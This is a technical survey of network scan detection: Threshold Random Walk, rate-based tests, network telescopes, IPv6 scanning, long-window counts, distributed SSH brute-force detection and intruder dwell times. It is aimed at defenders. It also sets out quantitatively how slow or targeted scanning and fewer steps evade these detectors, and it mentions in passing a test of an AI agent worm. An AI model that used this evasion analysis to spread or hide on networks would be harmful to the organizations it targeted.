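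A slow pace helps an intruder more against this test than against Threshold Random Walk, because the detector monitors a compromised machine's normal traffic mixed with the intruder's. Suppose an intruder makes one failed attempt an hour while the machine's owner successfully visits several new websites. The failure raises the ratio to 3, and the next successful visit brings it back to 1. A longer memory would not help, because the owner's successes keep canceling the failures. Schechter and colleagues suggested running a separate test for each destination port, which would separate web browsing from, say, remote logins. They did not expect the system to catch worms that start with a list of vulnerable machines or find targets among those the infected machine has already contacted.

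### Adding speed to the test

Targeted worms can still be fast, and in 2008 Jung and colleagues designed a test for that case. Rate-based sequential hypothesis testing, or RBS, ignores whether connections succeed and looks at how quickly a machine contacts new destinations. It assumes that these contacts occur at random times, at an average rate of *λ*₀ per second for a harmless machine and a higher rate *λ*₁ for a worm. After *n* contacts in *T* seconds, the likelihood ratio is

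Λ = (*λ*₁/*λ*₀)*ⁿ* e^(−(*λ*₁ − *λ*₀)*T*)

The ratio rises with each contact and falls as time passes. Unlike a rule with a fixed window, RBS can use more contacts when the evidence is unclear. With *λ*₀ = 3, *λ*₁ = 20, *α* = 0.00001 and *β* = 0.99, it flags a worm at the eighth contact if the worm contacts 100 new destinations a second. It needs at least seven contacts to raise an alarm, so a web page that opens a handful of connections at once does not trigger it.

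The formula also sets a minimum speed. Over a long period, the ratio rises only if the machine contacts more than (*λ*₁ − *λ*₀)/ln(*λ*₁/*λ*₀) new destinations a second. With these settings, that is about nine a second, or more than 770,000 a day.

Jung and colleagues then combined the two tests by multiplying their ratios, so that a machine could look suspicious by being fast, by often failing to connect, or by a moderate amount of both. They tried this on traffic from a laboratory and an Internet provider, with five targets in each. The targets were worms, scanners and two internal web crawlers that stood in for fast, targeted worms. The combined test missed one of the ten targets and raised six false alarms. RBS alone missed two and raised five, and Threshold Random Walk alone missed three and raised 28. Ten targets are too few to show that the combination is better than RBS alone. But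 Threshold Random Walk missed the crawlers because they rarely failed to connect, which shows why it is useful to measure speed as well.

The tests divide the possibilities as follows.

| | Most connections fail | Most connections succeed |
|---|---|---|
| **Many new destinations a second** | Both tests respond | RBS responds |
| **Few new destinations a second** | Threshold Random Walk responds | Neither responds |

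Slow spread belongs in the bottom right, along with nearly all harmless machines. Jung and colleagues said that even the combined test could not detect a worm if at least 70 percent of the machines on its target list were live and it made no more than several new contacts a second. They suggested running RBS over longer periods, since a machine that makes one new contact a second contacts 3,600 machines in an hour, far more than an ordinary machine.

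This would help against a worm at that speed, but contacting 20 new machines a day would still look ordinary. In the laboratory traffic used to design RBS, an ordinary machine contacted a new machine every 39 seconds on average.

### False alarms when machines come and go

All the tests that depend on failed connections assume that harmless sources seldom fail to connect. Alsaleh and van Oorschot examined this assumption using 2009 and 2010 traffic from networks at two universities. One network had 156 addresses and let its users run any software. Many of its services belonged to messaging and file-sharing programs, and these services became unavailable whenever someone closed the program, shut a laptop or left the network. Administrators kept much tighter control of the other network.

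To identify false alarms, Alsaleh and van Oorschot listed every service that had answered at any time during the recording. If a flagged source had tried only services on the list, it was very unlikely to be a scanner, because a scanner that guesses will almost certainly try a service that never existed. This method undercounts false alarms, since a harmless source may also have tried a service not on the list.

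On the open network, with settings close to the defaults, Threshold Random Walk flagged 5,071 sources, of which at least 2,383, or 47 percent, were probably harmless. Across ten groups of settings, this share ranged from 19 percent, with settings that flagged only 57 sources in two weeks, to 50 percent. On the controlled network, the share was under 1 percent in all ten tests by the same count. A looser count, which included any flagged source with at least one failed attempt at a listed service, raised the share to 24 percent in one of those tests.

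These percentages are shares of the alarms, not false alarm rates. Harmless sources usually far outnumber scanners, so a false alarm rate well under 1 percent can still produce thousands of mistaken alarms. The share is more useful to analysts, who have to deal with the alarms. Alsaleh and van Oorschot partly blamed false alarms for how few intrusion detection systems had adopted the scan detectors in the research literature.

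They changed the detector to keep a record of which services had recently been available and ignore failed attempts to reach them. With a one-week record, the modified test reduced false alarms on the open network by an average of 77 percent. At the near-default settings, a fifth of the flagged sources were still probably harmless. The change also removes evidence against a well-informed intruder, because a failed attempt to reach a machine that someone has just switched off no longer counts.

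Even the original test left more than 80 percent of sources undecided in every experiment on the open network. Many of them made too few connection attempts to be classified.

### Defaults in current tools

Current tools still rely heavily on counting. Zeek's documentation describes a script that looked for failed connections to 25 addresses on one port, or to 15 ports on one machine, within five minutes. In the forum thread *Scan::Address_Scan & Scan::Port_Scan*, a user asked why these alerts had stopped after an upgrade. The reply said that Zeek had removed the script in version 6.1 and that users should install a separate package.

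Sharma (2026), in *How Attackers Learn Your Network Before They Attack It*, calls the Simple Scan package a great default. It flags an outside source after failed connections to 25 different combinations of machine and port. The threshold is 250 for machines inside the network, whose connections fail more often for harmless reasons. The package discards its record of a source that has been quiet for 15 minutes. Sharma says it misses slow scanners, scans divided among many sources, and intruders who already have a list of targets.

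Simple Scan's short memory loses much of the improvement Threshold Random Walk made. If an intruder tried 20 addresses a day at even intervals, Simple Scan would discard its record between attempts, even if every attempt failed. If the intruder were outside the network, Threshold Random Walk with a one-day memory would flag it at the fourth failure, less than four hours after the first.

Other products offer similar choices between speed and false alarms. According to Cisco's *Pre-defined sensitivity levels for portscan detection*, the low setting may miss slow scans, the default medium setting may flag proxies and address translators (which put many machines behind one address), and the high setting uses a much longer window and lower counts. Elastic's *Potential SYN-Based Port Scan Detected* describes a rule that detects connection attempts from one source to ten or more ports.

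Suricata, another open-source intrusion detection system, lets users write their own counting rules. In the Suricata forum thread *Identifying a Network Scan*, a user named Tom asked for opinions on several rules that ChatGPT had drafted, including one for ten SYN packets from the same source within 15 seconds. That draft is an example of a counting rule, but it isn't evidence of Suricata's defaults.

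For networks that need more than Simple Scan, Sharma recommends scan-NG, a package from LBL that detects slow sources and checks whether a machine offers the service a source is trying to reach. If no machine on the network offers a service, even one attempt to use it is suspicious, so the detector doesn't need to wait for 25 failures. Simple Scan also makes limited use of what the administrator knows about the network, lowering a source's threshold from 25 failures to ten once it has tried three addresses that the administrator has declared unused.

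## Watching unused address space

A connection attempt to an unused address is stronger evidence of scanning than most failed connections, because there was never a service there to visit. A network telescope collects this evidence on a large scale. Its operator runs no services on a block of addresses but announces the block to the rest of the Internet, so that routers deliver traffic for it. A collector records every packet that arrives and sends no replies.

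A telescope also receives traffic from senders that are not intruders. Merit Network operates one of the largest telescopes, and its *ORION Network Telescope* lists malware and intruders looking for vulnerable machines, along with research services such as Censys and Shodan, which constantly scan the whole Internet. Typing errors and faulty software add some traffic. Much of the rest is backscatter from denial-of-service attacks. When an attacker floods a server with packets carrying random forged source addresses, the server replies to those addresses, some of which belong to the telescope.

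### The chance of catching a random probe

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, worked out how a telescope's size affects what it can record. Let *p* be the share of all addresses that belong to the telescope, and *r* the number of probes that a source sends per second. A random probe misses the telescope with probability 1 − *p*. If the source chooses each target independently, all *rT* probes that it sends in *T* seconds miss with probability (1 − *p*)^(*rT*). The chance that at least one arrives is therefore

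*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*rT*)

The mean wait follows from a similar argument. Let *N* be the average number of probes up to and including the first one that arrives. The source must send one probe, and with probability 1 − *p* that probe misses and the source needs another *N* probes on average. So *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*. At *r* probes per second, the mean wait is 1/(*rp*) seconds.

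Network engineers describe a block by the number of leading bits its addresses share. A /8 holds all addresses with the same first 8 bits, or 1/256 of the IPv4 space, and a /16 holds 1/65,536 of it. The table gives the mean wait for the first packet at ten probes a second (close to Code Red's rate) and at one probe an hour.

| Telescope | Addresses | Mean wait at 10 probes a second | Mean wait at 1 probe an hour |
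|---|---|---|---|
| /8 | 16.8 million | 25.6 seconds | 10.7 days |
| /16 | 65,536 | 1.8 hours | 7.5 years |
| /24 | 256 | 19.4 days | 1,900 years |

The first packet has a 63 percent chance of arriving within the mean wait. For a 95 percent chance, a /8 needs about three times the mean wait, which is 1.3 minutes at ten probes a second and 32 days at one an hour. If a source sends only ten random probes, the chance that at least one reaches a /8 is 1 − (255/256)^10, or 3.8 percent.

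In the formula, *r* and *T* appear only as a product, the total number of random probes, so sending the probes slowly delays the first packet to reach the telescope but doesn't make it less likely to arrive eventually. A random scanner needed about 57,000 probes to find one machine vulnerable to Slammer, and a /8 would receive about 220 of them at any speed. At one probe an hour, the scanner would go unrecorded for longer, but it would need six and a half years to find that machine.

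### How many packets make a scanner

One packet could come from a typing error or backscatter, so researchers usually wait for more before they call a source a scanner. CAIDA, a research center at the University of California San Diego (UCSD), runs the university's telescope. CAIDA's *UCSD Network Telescope* describes a dataset in which a scanner is a source that contacts at least 25 telescope addresses on the same port and protocol within five minutes. CAIDA took these numbers from Zeek's defaults.

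This definition makes detection depend on speed again. To reach 25 addresses in a /8, a random scanner must send an average of 25 × 256 = 6,400 probes, which takes about 21 probes a second over five minutes. Code Red sent roughly 11 a second, so an infected machine would have fallen short in most five-minute periods. A source that sends one probe an hour would never meet the definition, although the telescope would still record any packets that reached it.

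*An Internet-Wide View of Internet-Wide Scanning* (Durumeric, Bailey and Halderman, 2014) used a definition of a scan that allows more time. A source had to contact 100 addresses on one port, at an estimated rate of at least ten probes a second across the whole Internet, and its record was closed after 480 seconds without a packet. Merit's telescope then had 5.5 million addresses. A source probing random addresses at the minimum rate would almost certainly have sent the telescope a first packet within about five minutes, but would have needed nearly two hours to reach 100 of its addresses.

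Merit Network's current software closes a record after 627 seconds without a packet. Merit chose that interval so that a two-day scan at 100 probes a second would stay in one record. Packets from a much slower source end up in separate records, often with one packet each, and an analyst has to join them afterwards.

### The botnet scan of 2011

In February 2011, a botnet (a group of compromised machines under common control) scanned the entire IPv4 space in about 12 days. The UCSD telescope, then a full /8, recorded the probes sent to its addresses. Dainotti, King and Claffy (2012) reported in *Analysis of Internet-wide Probing using Darknets* that they found the scan only by chance, while studying Internet censorship in Egypt. They then checked their findings against large data sets from other researchers.

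About three million source addresses took part in the scan, according to Dark Reading's *Botnet Spotted Silently Scanning IPv4 Address Space For Vulnerable VoIP*. The botnet was looking for Internet telephone servers, probably to make free or fraudulent calls. It ordered its targets so that any one network received few packets a day. About a million of the sources sent only one probe that the researchers could observe.

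A count for each source would have missed the scan. If the botnet tried every address once, each source had about 1,400 addresses to cover, or one every 12 minutes. The telescope would have received 16.8 million probes over the 12 days, but only five or six from a typical source, so practically none of the sources could have reached 25 addresses in five minutes.

The scan was still enormous in total, because the botnet had no list of telephone servers and had to try every address. A large telescope can reveal such a scan even when every participant is slow, if someone looks at the traffic as a whole. Researchers found this one while examining the data for another reason, so the discovery is little help in estimating how many similar scans have gone unnoticed.

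### Machines known to exist

A larger telescope or a longer record can make up for a low probe rate, but neither helps if the intruder contacts only machines known to exist. In that case *p* is zero, so the chance that the telescope sees a probe, 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*rT*), is zero for every rate and duration. Even the flash worm that Staniford and colleagues imagined would send nothing to a telescope, except where its target list was out of date.

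Another reason an Internet telescope cannot detect lateral movement is that many organizations give their internal machines private addresses, such as those that begin with 10. Routers on the public Internet do not carry traffic for these addresses, so even a fast, random scan of such a network stays inside it. To detect one, the organization would have to watch its own unused addresses, for example by placing decoys on them.

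### Scanners that contact the cloud but not the telescope

On the public Internet, many sources choose targets more selectively than a random scanner but without a perfect list. In *DSCOPE*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel measured how many of these sources concentrate on cloud providers, which rent out servers and hold many of the machines worth attacking. They rented cheap virtual machines in 16 regions of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and observed each address for about ten minutes. Unlike a traditional telescope, DSCOPE completed TCP's opening handshake, though it sent no data afterwards.

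The comparison with Merit's telescope, ORION, covered one week in October 2022. DSCOPE collected about 14,000 address-hours of data (one address-hour is one address observed for one hour), and ORION collected 80 million. If sources chose their targets at random, only about one in 5,700 of their contacts with the two telescopes would go to DSCOPE. Pauley and colleagues calculated that, in that case, about 162 sources would have contacted DSCOPE but not ORION. They counted about 73,000, or 450 times as many.

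The researchers also tested each source separately. If a source that picks addresses at random contacts DSCOPE at all, the chance that it contacts three DSCOPE addresses and no ORION address is about one in 100 million. Of the 73,000 sources, 14,900 had contact patterns with less than a one in a million chance of occurring at random. The rest had made too few contacts to rule out random targeting with that much confidence.

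Only 869 of the 2.4 million sources that contacted ORION but not DSCOPE passed the same test. DSCOPE was so small that a source choosing addresses at random would have to contact about 79,000 ORION addresses before its absence from DSCOPE was surprising enough to pass, so the low count doesn't show that few scanners neglect the cloud.

The excess of sources in the cloud may have other causes. Cloud providers reuse addresses, so some sources may have been looking for a service that a previous customer ran. Pauley and colleagues therefore removed all traffic from AWS, along with sources that had contacted only one DSCOPE address and none at ORION. This left 125 times the expected number of sources. They think the true figure is between 125 and 450 times, because the filter probably also removed some real scanners.

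The test can't be used to distinguish sources that preferred the cloud from those that stayed away from the telescope. Some sources evidently used address lists, since addresses that Amazon had acquired recently drew 21 percent fewer scanners than older ones. A small group contacted machines later than random scanning would predict, apparently because another source had already found that the machines answered. About 90 percent of this group avoided ORION. Because the telescope never answers, sources following up on earlier scans would have no reason to contact it.

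### Telescopes in 2025 and 2026

The large telescopes have shrunk because IPv4 addresses are scarce and the owners want to use or sell theirs. Degen, Kempen and colleagues found in *Through a Smaller Lens* that UCSD's telescope had lost 34 percent of its addresses in ten years and Merit's had lost 96 percent. Ismail, Hammad and colleagues (2025) write in *Merit Network Telescope* that Merit's shrank by 60 percent in 2018, but they also report that it went from a /8 to about 500,000 addresses, which would be a 97 percent reduction.

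Two papers used data from April 2025. Degen and colleagues compared the UCSD and Merit telescopes with a smaller one at SURF, the Dutch research and education network. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (Kempen, Mok and colleagues, 2026) compared the UCSD and SURF telescopes with 336 silent virtual machines at five cloud providers. The table applies the earlier formulas to the sizes both papers report.

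| Telescope | Addresses | Mean wait at 10 random probes a second | Rate needed to reach 25 addresses in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD | 10.9 million | 39 seconds | 33 a second |
| Merit (ORION) | 476,000 | 15 minutes | 750 a second |
| SURF | 66,300 | 1.8 hours | 5,400 a second |
| Cloud machines | 336 | 15 days | 1.1 million a second |

The same rule for identifying scanners therefore works very differently at each telescope. Kempen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for how many addresses a source must probe within 15 minutes, and checked which ones kept the sources on public blocklists. They settled on 25 addresses for UCSD, 15 for SURF and 10 for the cloud machines. Using 25 in the cloud would have reduced the number of blocklisted sources from 3,626 to 2,670. A source that chose targets at random would have to send about 142,000 probes a second to reach even the cloud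 threshold of 10. Most sources that qualified there were therefore either extremely fast or aiming at cloud addresses.

Kempen and colleagues identified 941,000 scanners, of which only 0.6 percent qualified at all three telescopes. Degen and colleagues found much more overlap, with 37 percent of their sources reaching a /16 block at each of three telescopes within an hour. The results differ largely because Degen and colleagues counted any source that sent a packet and compared blocks of equal size. They calculate that a random scanner needs to send about 74 probes a second to have a 95 percent chance of reaching all three blocks in an hour. The same scanner would reach one of the 336 cloud machines only about once every two days, so it would never qualify as a scanner there. The 0.6 percent overlap is therefore weak evidence that scanners choose different parts of the Internet.

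The services that scanners look for are better evidence. Scanners that appeared only at UCSD or only at SURF most often targeted Telnet, an old remote login service that botnets often attack on household devices. Scanners that appeared only in the cloud mostly looked for encrypted web services, administration pages and mail. The most thorough 1 percent of them tried more than 2,400 ports, compared with 273 at UCSD and 37 at SURF.

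Degen and colleagues also found that each UCSD address received traffic from at least 20 percent fewer sources than an address in a block of the same size at Merit or SURF. Some senders apparently skip UCSD's well-known addresses. Others prefer networks that are in use. In July 2021, Izhikevich and colleagues compared Merit's telescope with two university networks and with honeypots, machines that pose as real services, at five cloud providers. According to Degen and colleagues, networks with legitimate services attracted more scanners.

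A silent telescope also misses what a scanner would do after finding a machine, because a TCP source that gets no answer to its SYN packet never sends its exploit. Active telescopes reply to capture more. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026) used one to study attempts to exploit web server software.

A search for slow sources needs long, unbroken records, which are hard to keep. Merit's archive should hold one file for each hour since October 2005, but Ismail and colleagues found that 28,549 of them, roughly one in six, were missing by June 2025. UCSD's telescope sometimes drops packets because its equipment can't keep up with the growth in traffic, according to CAIDA's *The UCSD Network Telescope*. In *Lessons Learned from Operating a Large Network Telescope*, Männel, Mücke and colleagues (2025) used other organizations' scans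 to check UCSD's data, which helped them discover misconfigured equipment.

### IPv6

IPv6, the newer version of the Internet's addressing system, uses 128-bit addresses. A single local network commonly has a /64, a block of 2^64 addresses. At a million probes a second, scanning all of them would take more than 580,000 years. Random scanning is therefore useless, and scanners must first find out where machines are likely to be. Almost nobody has a reason to probe the plentiful unused space.

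IPv6 scanning is nevertheless growing. In *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics*, Tanveer, Chan and colleagues (2025) examined traffic to 230,000 servers of a content delivery company. Between January 2022 and January 2024, weekly scanning packets rose from 10–60 million to about a billion.

Tanveer and colleagues set up 27 test blocks in the unused address space of a South Asian Internet provider to learn how scanners choose their targets. They announced a separate route to each block. For some blocks, they also registered domain names, obtained web certificates, added addresses to public lists of active machines or answered incoming packets. They estimated the effect of these signals by comparing each block's traffic with a statistical forecast of what it would have received without them.

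Traffic to the blocks, which had received almost none before, rose roughly a thousandfold. In one block, each additional signal increased traffic about tenfold. When the researchers withdrew the route announcements for two other blocks after four months, scanning there almost stopped within hours. Over ten months, the provider's telescope received 654 million packets, 98.4 percent of them in the test blocks. A listen-only Irish telescope on a much smaller block received about 300,000 packets in 16 months.

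An IPv6 telescope therefore has to advertise its addresses where scanners will look for them. This works for scanners that consult public routing data, domain names, certificates or lists of active machines. It does not detect an intruder, human or AI agent, who finds another machine's address on a compromised machine and connects directly to that address.

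## What slowness does to detection, and what it costs the intruder

The obvious way to catch an intruder who contacts only a few new machines a day is to count new contacts over a longer period. The small daily excess adds up while the random ups and downs of normal traffic partly cancel, so a long enough record should reveal the intruder.

### How long the count has to run

Suppose a machine normally contacts *λ* new destinations a day, and an intruder who controls it adds *ε* more. If the normal contacts occur independently and at a constant average rate, their number over *T* days follows a Poisson distribution, with mean *λT* and standard deviation √(*λT*). The intruder's contacts add *εT* to the total. This excess equals *z* standard deviations when *εT* = *z*√(*λT*), which gives

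*T* = *z*²*λ*/*ε*²

By that time the intruder has contacted *εT* = *z*²*λ*/*ε* new machines. The table uses *z* = 3 and *λ* = 2.

| New machines a day (*ε*) | Days until the excess stands out | Machines contacted by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 36 |
| 1/7 (one a week) | 882 | 126 |

Halving the rate quadruples the time and doubles the number of machines the intruder reaches. Against this test, a slower intruder gets further.

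These figures also make detection look somewhat easier than it is. After 18 days, a normal machine has contacted 36 new destinations on average, and the alarm threshold is 54. The compromised machine averages 54 by then, so it has about a one-half chance of having triggered the alarm. A harmless machine reaches 54 by chance about 0.3 percent of the time. With 10,000 machines, an organization would get about 30 false alarms every 18 days, or 600 a year. Raising *z* to 4 reduces false alarms to about one per period, but the test then takes 32 days at *ε* = 1 and 128 days at *ε* = 0.5.

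The value *λ* = 2 is also low. Jung and colleagues measured a rate of one new machine every 39 seconds, at which an ordinary computer would contact about 2,200 a day. With that baseline, an intruder who added one machine a day would take 55 years to stand out. The test is practical only for a much narrower count, such as the number of internal machines that a computer contacts for the first time in months.

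The baseline must also stay the same. An employee who joins a new project and starts contacting three new machines a day instead of two looks like an intruder with *ε* = 1. The operator has to estimate *λ* from earlier records. If those records cover a period of the same length as the one being tested, the error in the estimate doubles the variance of the comparison and therefore doubles *T*. If the intruder was already active in the earlier period, the estimate will include their contacts.

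Adding up the counts from many machines helps only if the intruder controls many of them. With *M* machines in total and *m* compromised, the detection time becomes *T* = *z*²*Mλ*/(*mε*)². This is shorter than the time for a single machine only if *m* is greater than √*M*, which is 100 when *M* is 10,000.

### Keeping only the unusual packets

A detector can link events that are weeks apart only if it still has a record of both. SPICE, which Staniford, Hoagland and McAlerney presented in 2000, saves space by ignoring ordinary packets. Hoagland explained on a mailing list that a fast program called Spade picks out the small share that are unusual, so SPICE can take more time to look for links among them. SPICE groups them by simulated annealing, a search method that tries many groupings and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. If Spade kept one packet in a thousand, the same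 storage would cover a period a thousand times as long as storing every packet would.

The filter, Spade, was useful even without SPICE. In *Detecting slow portscans with snort*, Kettler (2005) called it the only scan detector he had used that had decent success against scans of less than one probe a day, but added that it was in disrepair. This is one user's opinion, and he gave no count of false alarms, but it suggests that lack of maintenance was as much of an obstacle as the method.

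The method selects rare packets, which is a good way to find a scanner that guesses addresses. A connection to a busy file server on its usual port would probably be too ordinary to be selected, even if an intruder made it.

### Slow password guessing

The best evidence for long-window detection comes from attacks on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. Many servers run programs that block an address after too many failed logins. Botnets can stay under the limit by dividing their guesses among many addresses. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a system that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses. The attacking machines worked through usernames in order, starting at "aaa", and were almost perfectly synchronized. *The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned* (Hansteen, 2013) describes a similar botnet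 that apparently compromised Linux machines for several years.

Each address in such an attack does little, so Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, looked at failed logins across the whole site. They used eight years of records from LBL, covering 2,243 SSH servers and 4,364 users. They first removed the easily detected addresses, which had failed at least 20 times on one server within an hour and never succeeded. They then divided the remaining password login attempts into blocks of 100 and counted the failures in each. Legitimate users produced about seven failures per block.

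Their detector keeps a running sum. If *Yₙ* is the number of failures in block *n*, the sum is

*Sₙ* = max(0, *Sₙ*₋₁ + *Yₙ* − 12)

The 12 is the seven normal failures plus a margin of five. An average block lowers the sum by five, so in quiet times it stays near zero. If an attack adds ten failures to each block, the sum rises by five per block on average and passes the alarm threshold of 20 at the fifth block. LBL had about 500 logins a day, so five blocks take about a day. The operator doesn't have to choose a time window, because the sum keeps rising as long as the excess lasts.

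Javed and Paxson calculated how the threshold affects false alarms and delay. The third column converts their results to time at five blocks a day.

| Threshold | Blocks between false alarms | Time between false alarms | Blocks until detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 days | 1 |
| 10 | 144 | 29 days | 3 |
| 20 | 3,720 | 2 years | 5 |
| 30 | 99,548 | 55 years | 7 |
| 40 | 2,643,440 | 1,450 years | 9 |

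Above a threshold of 10, accepting two more blocks of delay makes false alarms about 26 times rarer. The reduction is this large because the attack is large compared with the noise. Ten extra failures are more than two standard deviations of a single block's count. By contrast, one new machine a day on top of a baseline of two is only 0.7 standard deviations of a day's count.

The paper gives figures of 3,720 blocks between false alarms and five blocks a day, so the threshold of 20 should have produced about four false alarms in eight years. The paper instead expects two a year, or 16 in all, which doesn't follow from those figures. When Javed and Paxson ran the detector on records from which they had removed the attacks, it raised 12 false alarms. Real users' failures therefore seem to cluster more than the model allowed.

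On the full records, the detector found 99 periods of apparently coordinated guessing. Nine were false alarms, and the other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns. Javed and Paxson identified the participating addresses by hand, looking for groups that tried the same servers or usernames. They identified 9,306 participating machines and wrongly included 37 harmless ones. Two of the campaigns led to break-ins, and LBL had apparently not noticed one of them.

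One campaign in September 2008 was both slow and targeted. Its 88 machines each made about nine attempts an hour, and all of them tried the same six usernames, all valid at LBL. The campaign did not appear in the records checked from four other sites. Neither a limit on each address nor a network-wide search for busy addresses would have caught it. The site's total number of failed logins revealed it, because even a guesser who knows the usernames gets most of the passwords wrong.

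The method also needs an attack to exceed a minimum speed. On average, the sum rises only if the attack adds more than five failures per block, or about 25 a day at LBL. Javed and Paxson estimated that 45 guesses a day could go unnoticed. They also excluded intruders who log in with a stolen password, since these produce no failures. Slow spread by such an intruder would not raise the sum, and searching for odd successful logins is difficult because so few of them are malicious.

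Later work has looked for other signs that separate addresses are used by the same attacker. In *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr reasoned that someone who spreads password guesses over many machines will probably run the same software on all of them, so they tried to identify the software. This evidence doesn't depend on how fast the attacker guesses.

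The LBL records also suggest how far off the Poisson assumption might be. If every login had the same independent chance of failing, the variance of the failures per block would have been about 6.5. The model that fitted the data had a variance of 18, because some users fail more often than others and one failure affects the next attempt. If the number of new destinations a machine contacts also had 2.8 times the expected variance, *T* would be 2.8 times as long, and the 18 days in the first example would become 50.

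### Spreading faster than the defenders clean up

Slowness has a price, because defenders get more time to find each compromised machine before it leads to another. Suppose that each one leads to *ε* more a day and that defenders remove it after *D* days. It then produces *εD* others in its lifetime. Spread sustains itself only if

*εD* > 1

Epidemiologists use the same condition to decide whether a disease can spread. At one new machine a week, a *D* of 14 gives 2, so the number of compromised machines doubles with each generation. A *D* of 5 gives 0.71, so the spread dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.5 machines, including the first.

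Slower spread gives defenders more time. Each machine infected with Code Red initially infected 1.8 others an hour, so the worm would have died out only if administrators had cleaned the average machine within 33 minutes. For Slammer, the limit was about 12 seconds. If an intruder takes a week to spread from each machine to the next, defenders have about a week to clean the average machine.

The AI agent worm from the 33-machine test falls in between. If its growth followed the same logistic curve as Code Red's, each copy produced roughly 0.6 others a day at first, and defenders would have had to remove each copy within about 1.7 days. Both figures are rough, and the test network was deliberately vulnerable.

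*D* depends on what finds the intruder. If the only detector is the long-window count, *D* is at least *T*, and *εD* is at least *z*²*λ*/*ε*. With *z* = 3 and *λ* = 2, this is 18/*ε*, which falls below 1 only when each machine contacts more than 18 new ones a day. A count of new destinations therefore can't contain slow spread by itself. The condition helps the defender only if something else sets a limit on *D* that holds however slowly the intruder moves.

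### How long intruders stay

The best-known figures on dwell time come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates intrusions for the affected organizations. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* covers its investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. An article carried by Fixed Intel gives 146 days for 2015, so the long-term trend is strongly downward.

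The median dwell time combines very different intruders. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) described criminal groups that aim for immediate impact and espionage groups that aim to stay. Median dwell time was 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases where North Koreans had obtained jobs as remote IT workers. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a program that gives an intruder lasting access to network equipment, averaged 393 days. According to longform.social, the median was nine days when the organization detected the intrusion itself and 25 when an outsider reported it.

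The table shows what these times would mean for an intruder who moves from each compromised machine to one new machine a week.

| Intrusions investigated in 2025 | Dwell time in days | *εD* |
|---|---|---|
| Detected by the organization | 9 (median) | 1.3 |
| All | 14 (median) | 2.0 |
| Reported from outside | 25 (median) | 3.6 |
| Espionage | 122 (median) | 17 |
| BRICKSTORM | 393 (mean) | 56 |

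Even the best group's dwell time of nine days is too long to stop spread at this rate. The true values of *εD* are probably higher, because Mandiant's figures run only until discovery, and removal takes more time. The condition also uses the mean dwell time, which a few very long intrusions can push far above the median.

The sample is another reason for caution, because it contains only intrusions that somebody discovered and hired Mandiant to investigate. The most successful slow intruders are therefore missing. In 14 percent of all cases, and in 44 percent of those involving ransomware, the victim learned of the intrusion from the intruder, usually through a demand for money, so those cases don't show how well detectors work. Nearly all the cases in the sample also reflect the pace of human intruders, since Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

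### One discovery can expose the rest

The condition *εD* > 1 assumes that defenders find compromised machines one at a time. Investigators who find one can usually get further leads from it, such as the machines it connected to, the accounts the intruder used and the files the intruder left behind. They can then search the whole network for the same traces.

If the first discovery exposes every compromised machine, even a spread with *εD* above 1 comes to an end. Suppose each machine has the same constant chance per day, 1/*D*, of being the one that defenders find. With *m* machines compromised, new ones appear at a rate of *mε* a day, and the first discovery comes at a rate of *m*/*D*. The chance that the next event is another compromised machine is then

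*mε*/(*mε* + *m*/*D*) = *εD*/(1 + *εD*)

however large *m* has become. It follows that the intruder takes *εD* further machines on average before the discovery. With *εD* = 2, that is three machines in all, including the first, whereas removal one at a time would let the spread double in every generation. With *D* = 122 days the average is about 18. Each additional machine gives the intruder another base but also gives the defenders another chance.

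Traces of a slow intrusion can disappear before defenders look for them. Kutscher points out that many organizations keep logs for 90 days, so after a BRICKSTORM intrusion of nearly 400 days they can't tell how the intruder got in or how far the intrusion spread. Some intruders also clear the logs, and BRICKSTORM often survives the usual clean-up. Defenders may then remove the compromised machine they found and miss others. This could happen with intruders like Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that has stayed in some networks for years.

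Short retention also limits the long-window count. With 90 days of records, *z* = 3 and *λ* = 2, the slowest intruder the count can detect contacts 3 × √(2/90), or about 0.45, new machines a day, which comes to about 40 over the 90 days.

### Detectors that can respond to each action

Some detectors look at what an intruder does and ignore how often. Endpoint detection may raise an alarm the first time a suspicious program runs, and a decoy may do so at the first contact. If such a detector notices each step with probability *q*, and the steps are independent, the chance that *k* steps all go unnoticed is

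(1 − *q*)^*k*

With *q* = 0.1 and *k* = 20, the chance of escaping detection is about 12 percent. The formula doesn't include time, so the chance is the same whether the 20 steps take an hour or a year. The same is true of random probes and a network telescope.

An intruder who knows the network can take fewer steps, which lowers the chance of being caught. One who needs only five steps to reach the right machine goes unnoticed 59 percent of the time. Taking fewer steps helps against detectors that judge each action separately, because they have fewer actions to judge, while moving slowly defeats detectors that count actions over time.

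A value of 0.1 is hard to achieve because the detector must not react to harmless actions that look similar. If 10,000 machines each perform 100 such actions a day, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 produces ten false alarms a day. Somebody must also act on the real alarms. Mandiant urges organizations to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, since the first intruder often passes access to a second group. The median time before this handoff was 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

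The 12 percent is too optimistic for the defender, because misses tend to come together. A detector that fails to recognize a technique once will probably fail the next time too, and an intruder who finds a method that works is likely to repeat it. Suppose a detector notices each step with probability 0.2 in half of all intrusions and never notices anything in the other half. The average is still 0.1, but the chance of 20 unnoticed steps is

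½ × 0.8^20 + ½ × 1 ≈ 51 percent

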